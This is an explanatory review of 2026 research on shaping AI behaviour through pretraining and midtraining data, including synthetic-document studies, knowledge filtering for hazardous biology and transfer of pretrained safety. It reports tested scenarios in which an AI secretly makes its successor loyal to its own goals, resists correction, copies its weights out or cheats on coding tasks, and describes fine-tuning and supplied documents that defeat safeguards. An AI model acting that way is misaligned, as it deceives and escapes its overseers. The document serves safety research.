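If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", a base model predicts what such a character would do. Its pretraining text contains many AI characters that deceive people or seize power, and some researchers worry that these characters make the model more likely to behave badly, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch on different amounts of text about such characters.

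Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One version used the ordinary data. Another excluded the roughly 9% of text that a keyword list flagged. The list included names such as "Skynet", technical terms such as "RLHF", and combinations such as "robot" with "kills". Two more versions kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly.

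The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, a model designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published work on AI safety. The synthetic documents cover the scenarios in the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, but not those in the 1,503 questions based on a textbook.

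The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. Post-training here means SFT and DPO on Olmo 3's data.

| Pretraining data | Articles, base model | Textbook, base model | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
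| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI. Adding them also helped on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answer to each scenario. Doing both lowered the base model's rate on the article questions to 4%, but that extra gain disappeared after post-training.

Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on the bad examples made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. However, when they added the bad examples only during midtraining, the post-trained model chose badly 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary data.

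### What a choice between two answers can show

A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the baseline's 45% may reflect indecision more than a leaning towards bad behaviour. The 51% after bad examples is also close to what guessing would give. The results from adding bad examples later in training are better evidence that such text can do harm. The base model's rate rose to 67% when they were added during midtraining and to 74% when they were added just after it.

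Guessing can't explain the fall to 9%, but the synthetic documents closely resemble the test. Even the textbook questions have the same author and format as the article questions and cover similar dilemmas. Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These did much worse than the targeted documents, and they acknowledge that the targeted documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason.

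Ordinary training can also produce similar scores. Olmo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, which weren't trained on these documents, chose badly on 17% and 15% of the article questions, compared with 13% for the model trained with good examples. When a system prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 8% for Olmo 2, 13% for Olmo 3 and 9% for the model trained with good examples. This suggests that a developer with a stronger training pipeline might gain less from the documents, but it doesn't show that they were useless, because the Olmo models differ in many other ways.

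The effect of the good examples lasted through another 728 million tokens of training on code and multiple-choice questions. But the examples did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.

### Adding the documents late, and what they cost

Repeating pretraining to test a new set of documents is expensive, so it matters whether the documents can be added later. Tice and colleagues compared three schedules for adding the good examples. The rates are for the article questions, measured after post-training with no system prompt.

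| When the good examples came | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only, roughly the last 10% | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% |
| A short extra stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% |
| Never | 0 | 45% | 35% |

The paper concludes that adding the documents only in midtraining captures most of the benefit. That is true for the base model, but after post-training this version kept only about half of the improvement, or about 80% with the system prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless. The short extra stage did better with the same number of synthetic tokens.

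The researchers report that average scores across seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. For the model with good examples throughout, the rounded average fell from 49% to 45%. Its ARC-Easy score fell further, from 85% to 74%, as did its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%.

Adding examples of bad behaviour throughout also lowered the PIQA score, to 54%, so good behaviour may not be the cause of the losses. Both kinds of synthetic document change a data mix that its creators had tuned on several of these benchmarks. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so they can't separate small losses from chance.

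### Larger models and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same amount of bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training that included no safety examples.

On the two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In chat tests, training on good or bad examples usually led to similar scores, and both did at least as well as training on neither. In agent tests, which included secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three averages didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI misbehaviour may make the issue more salient to a model, whether the AI in the example behaves well or badly. The experiment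 tested only one kind of document, in a fairly small amount. It also included no safety training, so it doesn't show whether the documents would make that training work better.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied a conflict between early and late data. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about an invented shipping charter that puts fairness rules above profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When the fair and most profitable choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, to favour profit over the charter lowered that rate to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

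Early documents did help with rules that the later examples never demonstrated. When the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but never involved two of its seven rules, charter documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53%, which would still be a poor rate for a safety rule.

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the models should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. The method also substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents. Anthropic uses documents based on Claude's constitution alongside example answers and reinforcement learning, and reports that all three reduce misbehaviour in unfamiliar tests. These documents explain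 principles that the later training also teaches, whereas OpenAI's reasoning training had no such examples and the altered shipping data contradicted the charter. Early text therefore seems to work best as support for later safety data.

### Is "safety data" one category?

In *Alignment Pretraining*, post-training raised the best model's rate of bad choices on the article questions from 9% to 13%. The researchers blame a mismatch in the safety data. Their documents are about loss of control, in which an AI deceives people, seeks power or resists correction, while Olmo 3's post-training examples mostly address misuse, in which a person asks the model for something harmful or toxic.

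When a user asks for a bomb recipe, the model has to recognise the request as harmful and refuse it. When an agent finds a way to copy its own weights to an outside server, nobody has asked for anything harmful, so there may be no request to refuse. This distinction is useful because thousands of examples of the first situation might teach a model little about the second, as Plaut's experiments with agents also suggest.

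However, the mismatch could explain why post-training failed to help the best model, but not why it did harm. The same post-training also improved the ordinary model, from 45% to 35%, and worsened the model that saw good examples last, from 1% to 15%. Two million conversations on mostly unrelated subjects may have weakened whatever each model had learned about the test. The rise vanished under the system prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the post-training with the misuse examples replaced by the same number of loss-of-control examples, and again with no safety examples at all.

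Even so, one safety score may not cover both problems. A recipe that does well on AdvBench's harmful requests could still produce an agent that hides its mistakes or resists being replaced.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Anthropic points out that refusals and filters on a model's answers leave its knowledge in place, so an attacker who gets past them can still use that knowledge. The risk is greater for open models, whose weights anyone can change.

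O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their models have the same size and the same amount of training as those in *Alignment Pretraining*, which reused their unfiltered model as its baseline. The filter works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology.
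2. A keyword search flags every training document that contains at least two of those terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.
3. The developer discards all the flagged documents, or has a small classifier pick out the ones that are really about dangerous subjects.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on the hazardous-biology questions from WMDP. When the models had to complete the answer instead of picking a letter, they did no better than chance. They showed no apparent overall loss on the non-biology subjects of MMLU, or on PIQA, HellaSwag and Lambada.

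The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on risky biology text for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples was enough to break Llama 3.1 8B's refusals. Fine-tuning can quickly change how a model uses the knowledge it has, but a model that lacks the facts has to learn them first.

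A model can still use a fact that was filtered out of its training data if it can look the fact up. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer. An agent with a search tool could therefore get around much of the protection. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it processes a forbidden subject, stopped the models from using the abstract this way. But no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information. The evidence is also limited, because the models had no chat training and the tests used only multiple-choice questions.

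Training on 300 million tokens takes little computation for a determined attacker. The researchers expect good training data to be harder to get, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

### When losing capability is the goal

The filter is meant to reduce capability, whereas in most of the experiments so far the reduction was an unwanted side effect of safety training. A developer who judged the filter by the model's score on hazardous biology would therefore reject it for working as intended. But testing only unrelated subjects could miss the loss to a vaccine researcher, who may need some of the same knowledge. Whether lost knowledge counts as a safety gain or a capability loss depends on the subject and the user.

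*Position* (2026) argues that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment often depends on context and preferences, while capability control sets hard limits that should hold even under attack.

Filtering sets those limits imprecisely. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an unavoidable trade-off between leaving in some dangerous text and removing useful text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues instead route each kind of dangerous knowledge into its own removable module. A developer could switch off the biology module for the public and leave it on for trusted laboratories. The method worked in models with up to 5 billion parameters, but Anthropic has not used it in production.

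Filtering also controls a model's behaviour less reliably than its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the pretraining data, and found that they didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because technical facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without any special knowledge. The results in *Alignment Pretraining* are consistent with this. Removing text about AI lowered the base model's rate of bad choices by 14 points, but only 4 points of that reduction remained after post-training.

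### When to start

If a model needs some understanding of harm to avoid it, a developer could rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced this rewritten material. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with text that a filter had rated safe. After 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, they added harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which a model refuses harmful requests. A fourth model was trained only on the safe text.

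With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were the ones that started seeing the rewritten material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and the least safe was the model that never saw it. After further fine-tuning on GSM8K, starting at 20% gave the best results.

The best starting point was different for SafeBeam, a method that relies on a special warning token the researchers inserted into harmful training text. When the model later writes an answer, SafeBeam drops drafts that are likely to lead to that token. Starting at the beginning of pretraining (0%) worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the token meant.

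Starting early didn't reduce general capability.

| Start of the safety material | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

The difference is largest on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Part of the gain may be because rewriting a harmful page keeps many of the facts that deleting it would lose.

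The experiment doesn't isolate timing, because a model that starts earlier also sees more safety material. Sam and colleagues reply that more material didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity can't explain everything. But safety could peak at an intermediate quantity. A cleaner test would give every model the same number of safety tokens and change only when they appear. The researchers also pretrained only one model for each starting point and repeated the safety tests only by sampling new answers from that model.

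### Can other models inherit pretrained safety?

Few developers can afford to pretrain every model twice. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B, a model pretrained on similar rewritten material, to teach ordinary models. As in OPSA, the teacher corrects the student's own answers, but here the teacher is a different model from the student. The students also trained on ordinary chat and safety examples.

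The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) on four tests, before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and the average score on four general benchmarks.

| Model and training | ASR before | ASR after | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B, the safety-pretrained model | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, trained on SafeLM's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
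| SmolLM2-1.7B, with SafeLM correcting its own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary safety training | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, with SafeLM correcting its own answers | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

All six models looked safe before fine-tuning, so a developer who tested them only at that stage would have missed the main difference between them. Both the teacher and the method mattered. When a teacher with only ordinary safety training corrected SmolLM2's answers in the same way, the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning was 15.8%.

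SafeLM's general training recipe is a more likely cause of its low general score than its safety material, although Shang and colleagues attribute the score to safety pretraining. The models that Sam and colleagues trained with the same architecture were about as weak, including the one trained without the rewritten material, which scored 4.9% on GSM8K, compared with SafeLM's 5.3%. A fair estimate of how much safety pretraining reduces general capability would require comparison with an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens.

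The inherited safety was also weaker than the original. When 10% of the later fine-tuning examples were openly harmful, the SmolLM2 student gave harmful answers 51% of the time, compared with 57% after ordinary safety training. At 20%, the student no longer had an advantage over ordinary safety training, while SafeLM itself gave harmful answers 23% of the time. None of these tests measured over-refusal.

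The same method can pass on a teacher's lack of knowledge. With the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* as the teacher, the student, Zephyr-7B, scored 31.3% on the WMDP biology questions, and 32.0% after fine-tuning on GSM8K. A standard method for erasing knowledge from a finished model gave a lower score at first, 28.1%, but it rose to 36.3% after the same fine-tuning. But the student's general average was only 51.4%, compared with 56.9% for the standard method. Fine-tuning on GSM8K was also a much milder test than the one the teacher had passed, because GSM8K teaches arithmetic and contains no biology to relearn.
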